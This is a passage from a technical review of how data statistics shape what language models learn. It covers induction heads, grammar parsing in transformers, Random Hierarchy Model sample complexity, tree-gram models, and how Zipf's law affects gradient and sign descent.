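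The small experiment has the same problem, since the flat version lost both the hierarchy and the hidden variable shared across the sequence. An induction head is directly useful in the hierarchical version. The same cue token precedes every answer, so the tokens that followed earlier cues are good evidence of what will follow the next one.

If induction heads depend on sequence-specific properties, hierarchical data without those properties should not produce these heads. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *What Survives the Reset* by training transformers on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of brackets. Every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, but brackets of different types may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". The rules and probabilities are the same for every sequence. These transformers formed no induction heads, but those trained on natural text did,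 as did those trained on English text with every word replaced by its part of speech.

| Training data | Hierarchical? | Hidden properties that change between sequences? | Induction heads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed n-gram text (Rohweder and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| In-context Markov chains (Edelman and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shuffle-Dyck (Fittschen and colleagues) | Partly | No | No |
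| Grammar with a word ranking for each document (Rohweder and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In all four cases, induction heads are associated with hidden properties that change between sequences. The evidence is not conclusive, because the networks differ in size and Shuffle-Dyck is only partly hierarchical. A direct test would be to train the same network on the grammar with one fixed word ranking, and on n-gram text with a new ranking for every document. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) describes "tree-grams", which are n-gram models that combine the context tokens step by step in a tree, with separate settings for context length and capacity. Experimenters could use them for further comparisons by generating text with a tree structure while keeping the context length fixed.

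Repeating token pairs can also make a sequence's own history useful, without changing the whole table. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, generated text from a single bigram table based on web text, but controlled repetition in the second half of each sequence. They varied how often a token A that had earlier preceded B came up again, and how often B then followed it again. Induction heads formed when both were high enough. When A recurred at 10% of positions, B had to follow it in very roughly a third of cases. With fully synthetic tables and frequent, reliable repetition, the heads formed whenever the next token depended on the current one. Grouping tokens into categories made a difference only near the threshold.

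*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) similarly reports that ordinary bigram sequences, which lack consistent repetition, do not lead to induction heads, but that the heads form if certain trigger tokens are always followed by the same partner within a sequence. Induction heads therefore probably require repetition that the model cannot predict from stored statistics. Such repetition occurs when each sequence has a new word ranking or transition table. It also occurs in natural text, where a name may appear ten times in one article and never in the next.

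Function vectors probably have a similar requirement, since they represent what is specific to the current prompt. Much less is known about compensation. None of these other studies tested it, and the proof that derives it from hierarchy relies on the doubtful assumption that the removed part contributes nothing on average once we know the sequence's hidden value. But a part that helps identify this value should, on average, push the prediction towards the tokens that go with it.

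### How a transformer parses

Parsing is a clearer example of what hierarchical data teach and n-gram data do not. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 model on text from context-free grammars. They trained each network on only one grammar, so hidden properties that change between sequences cannot explain what it learned.

The grammars had seven levels and produced texts of up to 729 tokens. The hardest ones used only three symbols per level, which made short stretches of text ambiguous. In one grammar, the hidden symbol 9 can become "3 3", 8 can become "1 2" or "3 3 1", and 12 can become "9 8". The tokens "3 3 1" may therefore be a complete 8, or a 9 followed by the first token of an 8, and telling which requires the surrounding text.

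The trained networks completed unfinished texts correctly most of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether the networks also represented the hidden symbols, which never appeared in training, by fitting a linear function that predicts each token's hidden symbol at every level from the networks' representations. In the hardest grammar, the function was right in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the level, for a trained network with rotary position encodings, the kind most current models use. For an untrained network, it was right in 45% to 71% of cases. At the end of a phrase, the trained network's representation of that position and its immediate neighbours was enough to identify the phrase's symbol.

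The attention patterns also followed the phrases. After subtracting the average attention at each distance, the researchers found that tokens at the end of a phrase attended strongly to the end of the nearest preceding phrase. Dynamic programming, a standard parsing method, needs this connection because it finds and stores short phrases first, then combines them into longer ones. In the text "3 3 1 2", it records a 9 that ends at position 2 and an 8 that ends at position 4. To combine them into a 12, a network at position 4 has to retrieve the 9 from position 2.

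This is good evidence that the networks store what a parser needs, but weaker evidence that they use this method. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a network whose attention was fixed in advance, with each head averaging over a window of past tokens. This network could not focus on the ends of phrases, yet the hidden symbols were just as easy to read from it. On the hardest grammar, its KL divergence from the true probabilities was 0.0011, compared with 0.0006 for the network with rotary encodings and 0.0046 for the original GPT-2 design. Attention to phrase boundaries therefore helps, but a network can learn most of the grammar without it.

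How much structure a network learns also depends on how much its task requires. DeBERTa, a transformer that fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides, identified the hidden symbols near the top of the hardest grammar's tree in only 78% of cases. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the 20 or so tokens around a gap are usually enough to fill it, so training does little to make the network learn the larger structure.

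### Formal languages before natural text

If hierarchical data teach something general, a network trained on them first should learn natural language faster. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, tested this by training networks briefly on a formal language and then on web text, a procedure they call pre-pretraining. Of the four formal languages they tried, Shuffle-Dyck helped most, and strictly nested brackets also helped. A language in which each text was a string followed by its exact copy made the results worse. A billion-parameter model trained only on web text reached a certain loss after 1.63 billion tokens. When trained on Shuffle-Dyck first, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer.

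Hu and colleagues also compared Shuffle-Dyck directly with n-gram data. They fitted unigram, bigram and trigram models to the Shuffle-Dyck text and trained networks on text generated by these models. All three kinds of generated text helped less than the original, and the trigram text came closest. This comparison is cleaner than the one with OLMo-1B because the trigram text matches the original's short-range statistics. The benefit therefore depends partly on longer-range structure, though that structure need not be hierarchical.

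Later work suggests that the benefit does not require hierarchy. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) briefly trained networks on simple tasks such as sorting a list, removing duplicates or merging two lists. The networks then reached the usual loss on web text with 55% of the usual data. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares bracket languages with structured tasks that have no grammar, and concludes that the benefit persists at scale but does not come from a grammatical prior.

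The benefit may also be temporary. Between the two stages, Fittschen and colleagues reset everything tied to the vocabulary so that only general mechanisms could carry over. After 10 million words of English in the main stage, earlier training on other English text lowered perplexity by up to 45%, compared with 11% for Shuffle-Dyck. Most of the difference came from induction heads. Copying the first layer and six attention heads of the English-trained network into an untrained one recovered 79% of the gain after 30 million words. A circuit the researchers built by hand, with no copied weights, recovered all of it.

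This advantage shrank once networks without preparation had formed induction heads. The benefit from Shuffle-Dyck was smaller, about 5% in a longer run, but it lasted, and after 300 million words Shuffle-Dyck was the better preparation. The bracket language therefore teaches something useful besides induction, but it is not known what. The effect is also not very robust. Fittschen and colleagues cite a replication in which the gains varied with model size, tokenizer and language. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) found that none of the synthetic data it tested helped as much as putting the same effort into more natural text, which contradicts Hu and colleagues' result for Shuffle-Dyck.

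### Broad categories before narrow ones

Word categories can also form a hierarchy, as when nouns divide into names of people and names of things. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, asked whether transformers learn broad or narrow categories first. Their artificial language has four categories of 40 words each, and every sentence contains one word from each, in the order M, N, P, Q. N, P and Q each split into two halves, and words from matching halves occur together. P and Q split further into quarters, and words from each quarter of P occur with words from only one quarter of Q. A filler word at the beginning or end keeps the network from relying on fixed positions.

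The researchers trained 100 very small transformers and tracked how much probability they gave to the correct category at each level. The networks learned the four broad categories first, then the halves, and finally the quarters. One network took about 24,000, 69,000 and 134,000 steps, respectively. Early in training, the networks overgeneralised. At step 15,000, one network was given the beginning of a sentence that allowed only ten of the 40 Q words. It ranked all 40 above every other word, in no systematic order. Some combinations that never occurred in training had a higher probability than ones that did.

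The order probably reflects how much each distinction lowers the loss, although Wang and colleagues do not make this argument. Knowing that the last word is a Q word narrows the choice from about 170 tokens to 40, which saves about 2 bits, and the broad categories help at other positions too. Knowing the correct half saves 1 bit on each of two words in the sentence, while knowing the correct quarter saves 1 bit on only one. Yüksel and colleagues' transformers also learned the most influential part of their Markov chain first.

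This kind of learning does not require nested phrases. Apart from the filler word, the original language is a bigram model, because the current word alone determines which words can follow. Unlike the random tables in most n-gram experiments, it gives words of the same category the same row of probabilities. When Wang and colleagues changed the order of the categories, so that the word determining what could follow was sometimes further back, the networks still learned the broad categories first. However, their networks had only one attention head and four numbers per embedding, which may have left no room for finer distinctions early on.

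## Can hierarchical structure be learned from local word statistics?

In artificial grammars with random rules, a learner can recover hidden phrases from word statistics alone. Phrases that come from the same hidden symbol occur with the same surrounding words, so grouping phrases by their surroundings reveals the symbols. Wang and colleagues' networks could find word categories similarly, because words of the same category had the same continuations. The phrase learner can then repeat the step on the groups it has found to recover larger phrases, though each level takes much more text than the one below it. The evidence that language models learn real grammar this way is still indirect.

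### A grammar with random rules

The Random Hierarchy Model is a family of probabilistic context-free grammars in which every sentence has a tree of the same shape. Each hidden symbol expands into s symbols of the next level, so L levels of rules produce a sentence of s^L tokens. Every level has its own v symbols, and every hidden symbol has m equally likely rules. The experimenter draws the rules at random, except that no two hidden symbols can share an expansion. Any valid group of s symbols can therefore come from only one hidden symbol.

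Here is a grammar of this kind with s = 2, L = 2, v = 3 and m = 2:

| Level | Rules |
|---|---|
| Top | X → PQ or RP; Y → QR or PR; Z → QP or RQ |
| Middle | P → ab or ca; Q → bb or ac; R → ba or cc |

Generating a sentence starts with picking one of the three top symbols at random, for example X, and then one of its two rules, for example PQ. Expanding P into "ca" and Q into "bb" then gives the sentence "cabb". Three top symbols and three choices between two rules give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 equally likely sentences.

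The middle rules use only six of the nine possible pairs of tokens, since no symbol expands into "aa", "bc" or "cb". If the rules at both levels used all nine pairs, all 81 strings of four tokens would be equally likely, and the text would contain no evidence of the tree.

### Grouping pairs by what they predict

A learner that doesn't know the rules can still count how often each token appears in fourth position after each opening pair. With enough sentences, the frequencies approach these values:

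| Opening pair | Hidden parent | Fourth token is a | Fourth token is b | Fourth token is c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab or ca | P | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| bb or ac | Q | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| ba or cc | R | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The pairs "ab" and "ca" differ in both positions, but they give the same prediction for the fourth token because the choice between them comes after the choice of P and doesn't affect the rest of the sentence. The learner can therefore group "ab" and "ca" together, and this group corresponds to the hidden symbol P. Single tokens are not enough, since an opening "a" can come from either P or Q.

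The same step works one level up. In a grammar with a third level, X, Y and Z would come from higher symbols, and more tokens would follow. The learner would replace each pair with the name of its group, so "cabb" would become PQ. PQ and RP both come from X, so they would predict the same later tokens, and the learner would group them too. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) turns these steps into an algorithm and proves that it recovers the hidden symbols of the Random Hierarchy Model.

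Predicting a token with the help of the hidden symbols takes a far smaller table than an n-gram model needs. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) studies grammars with three levels of rules and 32 symbols per level, in which each symbol can be replaced by any of 8 pairs of symbols from the level below. Such a grammar produces about 67 million different eight-token sentences, and a table that predicts the last token from the other seven has to cover nearly all of them. But the last token depends only on the token before it, the hidden symbol that generated the pair before that, and the hidden symbol that generated the first four tokens, which together have at most 32³ = 32,768 combinations.

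### How much text each level takes

To find the hidden symbols, the learner has to measure correlations, and a limited amount of text gives only rough measurements. The correlation between token μ at one position and token ν at the end of the sentence is

P(μ and ν) − P(μ) × P(ν)

It is zero if the two tokens are independent. With P sentences, the random error in this estimate is about 1/(v√P), so the learner can detect only correlations larger than that. In the Random Hierarchy Model, correlations shrink with every level that separates two tokens in the tree. Setting their typical size equal to the error gives the number of sentences needed to detect correlations between tokens whose lowest common ancestor is ℓ levels up:

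v × m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

For the grammar with 32 symbols and 8 rules, Cagnetta and Wyart's formulas give these figures:

| Distance from the last token | Typical correlation | Sentences needed | Tokens still possible in last place, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0017 | 340 | 8.7 |
| 2–3 | 0.00021 | 22,000 | 3.1 |
| 4–7 | 0.000026 | 1.4 million | 1.7 |

The last column assumes the learner uses all the context up to that distance. With 100,000 sentences, the error is about 0.0001. The learner can use the three tokens before the last one, but the correlations with earlier tokens are too small to distinguish from noise. A small training set thus has the same effect as a short context window. Measuring whole pairs instead of single tokens does not change the thresholds, because it reduces the correlation and the error by the same factor.

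Each additional level doubles the length of the sentence and multiplies the required data by m², or 64 in this example. That is a large increase, but it is much smaller than for counting, because a fourth level would raise the number of possible sentences from 67 million to about 10^15.

Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers to predict the last token of each sentence. As the training set grew, the loss on new sentences fell in steps, at roughly the predicted sizes. With a shorter context window, the loss followed the first steps and then stopped falling.

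N-gram learning also produces steps in the loss, so the steps alone do not show that a network groups phrases. A more direct test used convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring positions layer by layer. The researchers changed the tokens below a hidden symbol but kept the symbol, like replacing "ca" with "ab" in the small grammar. Once the training set exceeded the predicted size, the networks' internal representations hardly changed in response, but they did change when the hidden symbol changed, a property that an n-gram table lacks.

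Transformers seem to learn the hidden symbols in the same order. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) studies grammars whose symbols each expand into three others. At each stage of training, a linear classifier could read the hidden symbol which that stage required from the network.

Cagnetta and Wyart did not prove that gradient-based training carries out this grouping. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that such training can succeed in a related task, where the network is given the whole sentence and must predict the symbol at the root of the tree. The number of examples needed grows roughly as m^L. The proof is for a convolutional network with one layer per level of the grammar, trained one layer at a time, whereas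 ordinary training adjusts all layers together. It also requires the network's layout to match the tree already.

### Why convolutional networks learn faster here

The amount of text a network needs also depends on its design. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, to every group of neighbouring positions. The convolutional networks were built to fit the tree, with each filter covering exactly one group of s symbols and each layer corresponding to one level.

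The grammar's rules are the same everywhere in the sentence, so a convolutional network can learn to recognise P from the pair closest to the last token, where the correlation is strongest. The same filter will then recognise P at every other position. To find the next level, the network can correlate the last token with hidden symbols instead of tokens. These correlations are stronger because hidden symbols are closer to the last token in the tree.

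A transformer has no built-in knowledge of which tokens form a group. The theory assumes that it has to detect the correlations of distant tokens directly, so the two designs need different amounts of data to find ℓ levels of hidden symbols:

| Network | Sentences needed | For ℓ = 3, with 16 symbols and 4 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | v × m^(2ℓ+1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1)) | 350,000 |
| Convolutional network | v × m^(ℓ+2) / (1 − m/v^(s−1)) | 22,000 |

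These figures are orders of magnitude because the theory does not determine the constant factor. The measured loss curves fell at the predicted rates for several choices of v and m. Switching the transformer to the simpler training method used for the convolutional network delayed its learning but did not change the rate.

To find the cause of the difference, the researchers trained a third network that processed the same groups of positions as the convolutional network but had separate weights for each group. It matched the convolutional network through the first two steps in the loss. The later steps took longer and followed the transformer's curve, apart from a constant factor. Reusing the same weights at every position therefore explains most of the convolutional network's advantage at the higher levels.

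The comparison favours convolutional networks, because the experimenters gave them the correct tree in advance. It also used simplified transformers without feed-forward networks. Phrases in real sentences vary in length, so no fixed-size filter fits them all, and attention may be more useful there.

### When the shape of the tree varies

A learner that doesn't know the tree's shape has to parse, or work out where each phrase begins and ends. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) extends the Random Hierarchy Model to include this problem. Each hidden symbol now has m2 rules that produce pairs and m3 rules that produce triples. After L levels, a sentence can have any length from 2^L to 3^L tokens. With six levels, a typical sentence has about 244 tokens and some 10^38 possible tree shapes.

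Varying lengths also make the text ambiguous, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars. No two symbols produce the same pair, and no two produce the same triple, but a pair can also occur inside a triple. If the rules include A → ef, B → def and C → efd, the paper's example sentence "efdef" can be "ef" followed by "def", which gives AB, or "efd" followed by "ef", which gives CA. If X produces AB and Y produces CA, even the root is uncertain. English has similar cases, such as "the complex houses soldiers", where a reader may first take "the complex houses" as a noun phrase and only later realise that "houses" is the verb.

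Sometimes the rest of the sentence settles such a question, because only one reading leads to a complete tree. This becomes less likely as the rules use a larger fraction of all possible pairs and triples. A simplified calculation suggests that sentences begin to have many competing readings when this fraction exceeds about one half.

Parley and colleagues trained networks to classify sentences by their root symbol. Unlike in next-token prediction, each training sentence came with the correct root as a label. The researchers also devised an algorithm that learns the rules from such data:

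1. For every pair of neighbouring tokens, it measures the correlation with each possible root, averaged over all positions in the sentence.
2. It keeps the pairs with strong correlations. With a large vocabulary, these are the pairs that a single rule produced. Accidental pairs, such as the end of one phrase and the start of the next, have much weaker correlations.
3. It groups pairs with the same pattern of correlations. Each group corresponds to a hidden symbol.
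4. It measures the correlations for triples. Part of a triple's correlation may come from a valid pair inside it, so the algorithm subtracts the pairs' contribution. It then assigns the triple to the group whose pattern best fits the remainder.
5. It marks every stretch of text that one of the new rules could have produced, and repeats the process with the hidden symbols in place of tokens.

The last step also marks some stretches that match a rule by accident, like "ef" at the start of "efdef" when the true reading begins with "efd". Parley and colleagues prove that these accidental matches contribute very little to the average correlations when the vocabulary is large, so the algorithm can learn the next level without removing them.

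The proof assumes exact correlations. With a limited number of sentences, the bottleneck is usually the triples, because there are more of them and each is rarer. The predicted number of training sentences is roughly

v × m3 × m2^(L−1) × (2/p2²)^(L−1)

where p2 is the probability that a symbol expands into a pair. Suppose that pairs and triples are equally likely, the vocabulary has 16 symbols, and the rules use a quarter of all combinations. Then m2 = 4 and m3 = 64, and the formula gives about 33,000 sentences for two levels and a million for three. Each level multiplies the required data by 32 and the typical sentence length by 2.5, so the data requirement grows roughly as the fourth power of length. It does not grow exponentially with length, as it would for a table of whole sentences.

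To test the formula, the researchers trained convolutional networks on grammars with different vocabulary sizes v. For three-level grammars whose rules used a quarter of all combinations, the formula predicts that the required data grows as v^5. Dividing each training-set size by this prediction made the learning curves for different vocabularies nearly coincide. In grammars so ambiguous that the root was often uncertain, the networks' loss approached the lowest possible value.

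Transformers also followed the predicted growth, but the comparison covered only grammars with little ambiguity, where each symbol had a single rule for pairs. The evidence that networks can learn strongly ambiguous grammars at the predicted rate therefore comes from convolutional networks. For grammars with three levels, transformers needed more data than the convolutional networks, and a network with separate filters for pairs and triples needed far less data than either.

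Correctly predicting how much data the networks need is indirect evidence about how they learn, since another method that relies on the same correlations would need a similar amount. For example, Parley and colleagues did not show that the networks subtract the contribution of pairs. They also did not test next-token prediction, where correlations with the token to be predicted would have to replace the root labels. Their grammars give every token the same depth in the tree, which rules out the recursive nesting in sentences with "if … then".

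The method depends on the rules leaving useful correlations, which random rules usually do. An exception is a grammar with two symbols, Even and Odd. Even expands into Even Even or Odd Odd, and Odd expands into Even Odd or Odd Even. At the bottom, Even is written as 0 and Odd as 1, so the root is Even when the sentence has an even number of 1s and Odd otherwise. Any part short of the whole sentence is equally likely under both roots, so no local correlation helps identify the root. Parley and colleagues note that learning becomes virtually impossible for long sentences when the rules remove the relevant correlations in this way.

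### Signs of hierarchy in real text

Cagnetta and Wyart tested part of their theory on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, with single characters as tokens. In the Shakespeare text, correlations fell with distance as a power law with an exponent of about 1.4. For a training set of size P, the sampling error falls as 1/√P. The distance over which correlations can be detected should therefore grow as P^(1/2.8), so doubling it takes about seven times as much text. As predicted, the loss of transformers with limited context windows stopped falling at a training-set size that grew with the window at about this rate.

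This is good evidence that the amount of data limits how much context a model can use, but the argument requires only that correlations weaken with distance, so it isn't evidence of tree structure.

The internal activity of language models offers a closer comparison with artificial grammars. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, first trained a transformer on a five-level Random Hierarchy Model. In its first layer, the representation at the end of each pair encoded the pair's hidden parent. In the second, the representation at the end of each group of four encoded the symbol one level higher. The third and fourth layers matched the levels of the hierarchy less exactly. Higher-level symbols also remained encoded over longer stretches of the sentence because they govern more of it.

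A symbol that persists makes the network's activations similar at positions far apart. Cagnetta and Acevedo therefore measured how the average similarity between activations at two positions changes with the distance between them. In the artificial grammar, the similarity extended over longer distances in deeper layers. In the fourth layer, the persistence of the known hidden symbols accounted for 55% to 95% of the similarity, depending on the distance.

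Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, showed the same trend on ordinary text. Nobody knows the hidden symbols of real language, so the researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activity into separate features. Many of these features respond to a recognisable topic or kind of text. Features in deeper layers stayed active for longer, and removing the persistent ones made distant activations less similar.

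These results fit a hierarchy in which deeper layers represent larger units of text. But persistence shows only that deeper layers track slowly changing properties, not that these properties are arranged in a tree. A feature for cooking, for example, could stay active throughout a recipe without being part of any nested structure.

### Fitting trees to real text

Tree-grams, tree-shaped n-gram models that Das and colleagues introduced in November 2026, offer a way to test tree structure without knowing the grammar. Each node is a list of d numbers instead of a predefined grammar symbol, and training determines what the numbers represent.

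A tree-gram with n = 8 starts with seven context tokens and an empty place for the eighth. It builds its prediction with two operations. An order-3 merge takes two neighbouring nodes, multiplies them number by number and applies a trained matrix, so the effect of each node depends on the other. An order-2 merge applies a trained matrix to a single node. Three order-3 merges and two order-2 merges reduce the eight nodes to five, and further merges reduce these to three and then two. Information then passes back down along the last node of each layer to the empty place, where the model converts it into next-token probabilities. (As in a transformer, small feed-forward networks and normalisation accompany the merges.)

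A larger n lets the model use older tokens, and a larger d lets it store more about the tokens it already uses. In an ordinary n-gram table, choosing n also fixes the number of entries.

Das and colleagues trained tree-grams on 529 million tokens of TinyStories. To judge the results, they estimated the conditional entropy for each context length from the losses of several well-trained language models, including transformers and Mamba. The losses were very similar, which suggests the estimate is nearly right, though the models could still share a weakness.

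Tree-grams matched the estimate up to about n = 8, a length at which counting is already difficult because 60% of the 8-grams in the data occur only once. At longer contexts, tree-grams still did better than all the other n-gram methods tested. Compared with transformers of the same size and training length, they beat the shallow ones up to about n = 8 and fell behind the deep ones at longer contexts. Increasing d narrowed the gap. Das and colleagues point out that some of the gap may reflect poor training settings for tree-grams, because researchers have much more experience training transformers.

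A tree with a few layers can therefore capture nearly all the predictable structure within eight tokens of simple stories. This is modest evidence that language is hierarchical, because language models wrote TinyStories in deliberately simple English, and eight tokens leave little room for nested clauses. Deep transformers also reached the estimated entropy without a built-in tree.

If certain trees fit real sentences much better than others, the choice of tree shape should affect the loss. Das and colleagues tried seven fixed shapes that differed in where the order-3 merges occurred along the text. With suitable training settings, all seven reached nearly the same loss. For n = 32, the loss was 1.847 nats for a shape with these merges at the start and 1.805 nats for one with them at the end.

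In another version, the model could use a different shape for each stretch of text. With n = 32 there are 36,720 possible shapes, and the 100 most probable ones received between 70% and 91% of the total probability. Removing up to 95% of the merge options at each level hardly affected the loss. The most probable shapes do not appear to be the natural trees of English, because two runs with different random starting weights had none of their top 100 in common. Their top 500 had at most three in common, fewer than the seven or so expected by chance.

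The preference for a few shapes therefore seems to come mostly from the random start of training. Many trees work about equally well, and a model needs only a few of them. The experiment's design also makes linguistic trees hard to find, because the training text consists of 32-token windows that can begin anywhere in a sentence. A tree that matches the phrases in one window will usually cut across the phrases in the next.

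## How do data statistics shape optimiser performance and scaling laws?

In a simple bigram model, the word frequencies of real text make gradient descent slow, and an optimiser that resembles Adam needs far fewer steps. Transformer loss tends to fall as a power law as data or parameters grow, even when the training text is a random walk with no linguistic structure. On real text, two measurable statistics seem to set the exponent for data: how fast correlations between tokens weaken with distance, and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows.

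A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to a resource such as the number of parameters N or the number of training tokens D. The usual form has one equation for each resource, with the other held fixed:

loss = E + A / N^a

loss = E + B / D^b

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much of the resource one adds. A and B are constants, and the exponents a and b set how quickly the loss falls. Doubling the data halves the gap above E if b = 1, but reduces it by only 13% if b = 0.2, in which case halving the gap takes 32 times as much data. Developers fit such curves to small training runs to plan large ones, so it would help to know what determines the exponents.

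### Why rare words slow gradient descent

In most texts, the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, which is known as Zipf's law. Kunstner and Bach (2025) worked out how this affects training in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*. They let the frequency fall as 1/k^z, where z = 1 gives Zipf's law, and assumed that the words following any given word have frequencies of the same form.

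The model is a V-by-V table of weights whose row i is the prediction for the token after token i. Training minimises the squared difference between this row and a list with a 1 for the token that came next and 0s elsewhere. The loss after any number of training steps has a simple formula, although training isn't needed to find the best weights, since they can be calculated directly by counting how often each token follows another.

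Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Only examples whose current token is i affect row i, so the row's gradient is proportional to the token's frequency p_i. With step size η, each step multiplies the remaining error in the row by 1 − η × p_i. The most common token limits the step size, since the error in its row would grow if η exceeded 2/p_1. Kunstner and Bach use η = 1/p_1, so the factor for the k-th most common token is 1 − 1/k^z.

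Under Zipf's law, the row for the most common token is then correct after one step. The error in the tenth row shrinks by 10% per step, and the error in the 10,000th by 0.01%, so that row needs about 7,000 steps to halve its error. These slow rows matter because each token's share of the initial loss equals its frequency, and with a vocabulary of 50,000, tokens outside the 1,000 most common make up 34% of the text.

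After t steps, the model has learned roughly the 2t most common tokens. For z = 1, the share ε of the reducible loss that remains is approximately

ε = 1 − log(2t) / log V

which gives t = ½ × V^(1−ε). This is not a power law in t. With 50,000 tokens, every doubling of the number of steps removes another 6.4% of the initial gap, until the model has learned the whole vocabulary.

### How sign descent avoids the problem

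Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by the average size of its recent gradients, which makes the steps more equal across weights. Sign descent is a simplified version that moves every weight by the same amount η, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. A token's frequency changes the size of the gradient but not its sign, so sign descent moves the weights for rare tokens as fast as those for common ones.

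The disadvantage is that once a weight is within η of its target, it keeps jumping back and forth across it, with a typical error of η/2. A row has V weights, so these errors add about V × η²/4 to the loss. A smaller η would reduce them, but a weight can move at most η × T in T steps, so η has to be at least proportional to 1/T. The leftover loss is therefore proportional to V/T², and the number of steps needed to reach a share ε is proportional to √(V/ε).

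For large vocabularies, Kunstner and Bach derive these rates, up to constant factors:

| Frequencies fall as 1/k^z | Steps for gradient descent | Steps for sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| z below 1/2 | V^z × log(1/ε) | (1/ε)^(1/(2−4z)) |
| z = 1/2 | V^(1/2) × log(1/ε) | V^((1−ε)/2) |
| z between 1/2 and 1 | V^z × log(1/ε) | √(V/ε) |
| z = 1 (Zipf's law) | V^(1−ε) | √(V/ε) |
| z above 1 | (1/ε)^(z/(z−1)) | √(V/ε) |

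With the constants included, Kunstner and Bach's formulas for z = 1 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens imply that gradient descent needs about 8,500 steps to remove 90% of the reducible loss, while sign descent needs about 260. Removing 99% takes about 22,000 and 870 steps, respectively. Sign descent is roughly 30 times faster here. Kunstner and Bach mention a 100-fold speed-up for common vocabulary sizes, but they seem to be comparing only the growth rates V and √V.

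The ranking reverses when token frequencies fall off faster. At z = 2, the ten most common tokens make up 94% of the text, so gradient descent hardly needs to fit the rest. It removes 90% of the reducible loss in about 15 steps, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Sign descent needs about 320 steps with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and more with a larger one, because it keeps disturbing thousands of weights that should stay near zero. The ranking reverses only if the vocabulary is large enough for the target accuracy. With 50,000 tokens, gradient descent needs about 1,450 steps to remove 99% of the reducible loss, and sign descent needs about 1,070.

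Kunstner and Bach also trained the bigram model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, both optimisers came close to the predicted loss curves. As the vocabulary grew, the number of steps needed grew at the predicted rates, although they fitted the constant factors to the data. For sign descent, they chose the step size to suit the planned number of steps, since no single value is best for both short and long runs.

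### Rare words also require capacity

A real language model does not have a separate weight for every pair of tokens. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) gave each token a fixed random embedding of w numbers and trained only the matrix that turns embeddings into predictions. They calculated the lowest loss such a model can reach, however long it trains.

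If the width w equals V^q, where V is the vocabulary size and q is below 1, then under Zipf's law and with plenty of data, about 1 − q of the reducible loss remains. Gradient descent on the full table leaves the same share after about V^q steps. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a width of 224 is the square root of V, so about half of the reducible loss remains. Zipf's law corresponds to an exponent z of 1. When z is above 1, the remaining loss falls as the power law 1/w^(z−1). When z is below 1, the width has to grow in proportion to V to remove any share of the reducible loss in the limit of large V.

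Enoch and Dohmatob measured z = 0.935 for WikiText-2, a sample of Wikipedia articles, and 0.944 for OpenWebText. Real text is therefore close to the hardest case for gradient descent in Kunstner and Bach's analysis. The formula for width probably overstates the width real models need, because trained embeddings, unlike random ones, can use similarities between words.

### What changes with small batches

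Kunstner and Bach compute every gradient from the whole training set. In practice, each step uses a small random batch, and most batches do not contain a given rare word. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, shows that this can cause a lasting error. When gradient descent trains a model that learns only token frequencies, a batch without a certain token lowers that token's score a little, and a batch with it raises the score a lot. These changes balance when the predicted probability equals the token's frequency. Sign descent makes every change the same size. If a token occurs in one batch out of 100, its score goes down 99 times for every time it goes up, and it keeps falling however low it already is. This happens to every token that occurs in fewer than half of the batches.

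Adam has a milder form of the problem, which depends on how long it remembers past gradients. The average gradient size is largest just after a rare token has appeared, so Adam shrinks exactly the step that should raise the token's score. Kar trained a small network on a fixed Markov chain with 2,048 tokens and Zipf-like frequencies, and measured the KL divergence from the true probabilities:

| Optimiser | KL divergence | Average probability of rare tokens, relative to their frequency |
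|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.094 | 0.80 |
| Adam, memory of about 1,000 steps | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Adam, memory of about 20 steps | 0.228 | 0.07 |

(The averages in the last column are geometric means. Gradient descent has no such bias in theory, so its 0.80 indicates that training was not quite complete.)

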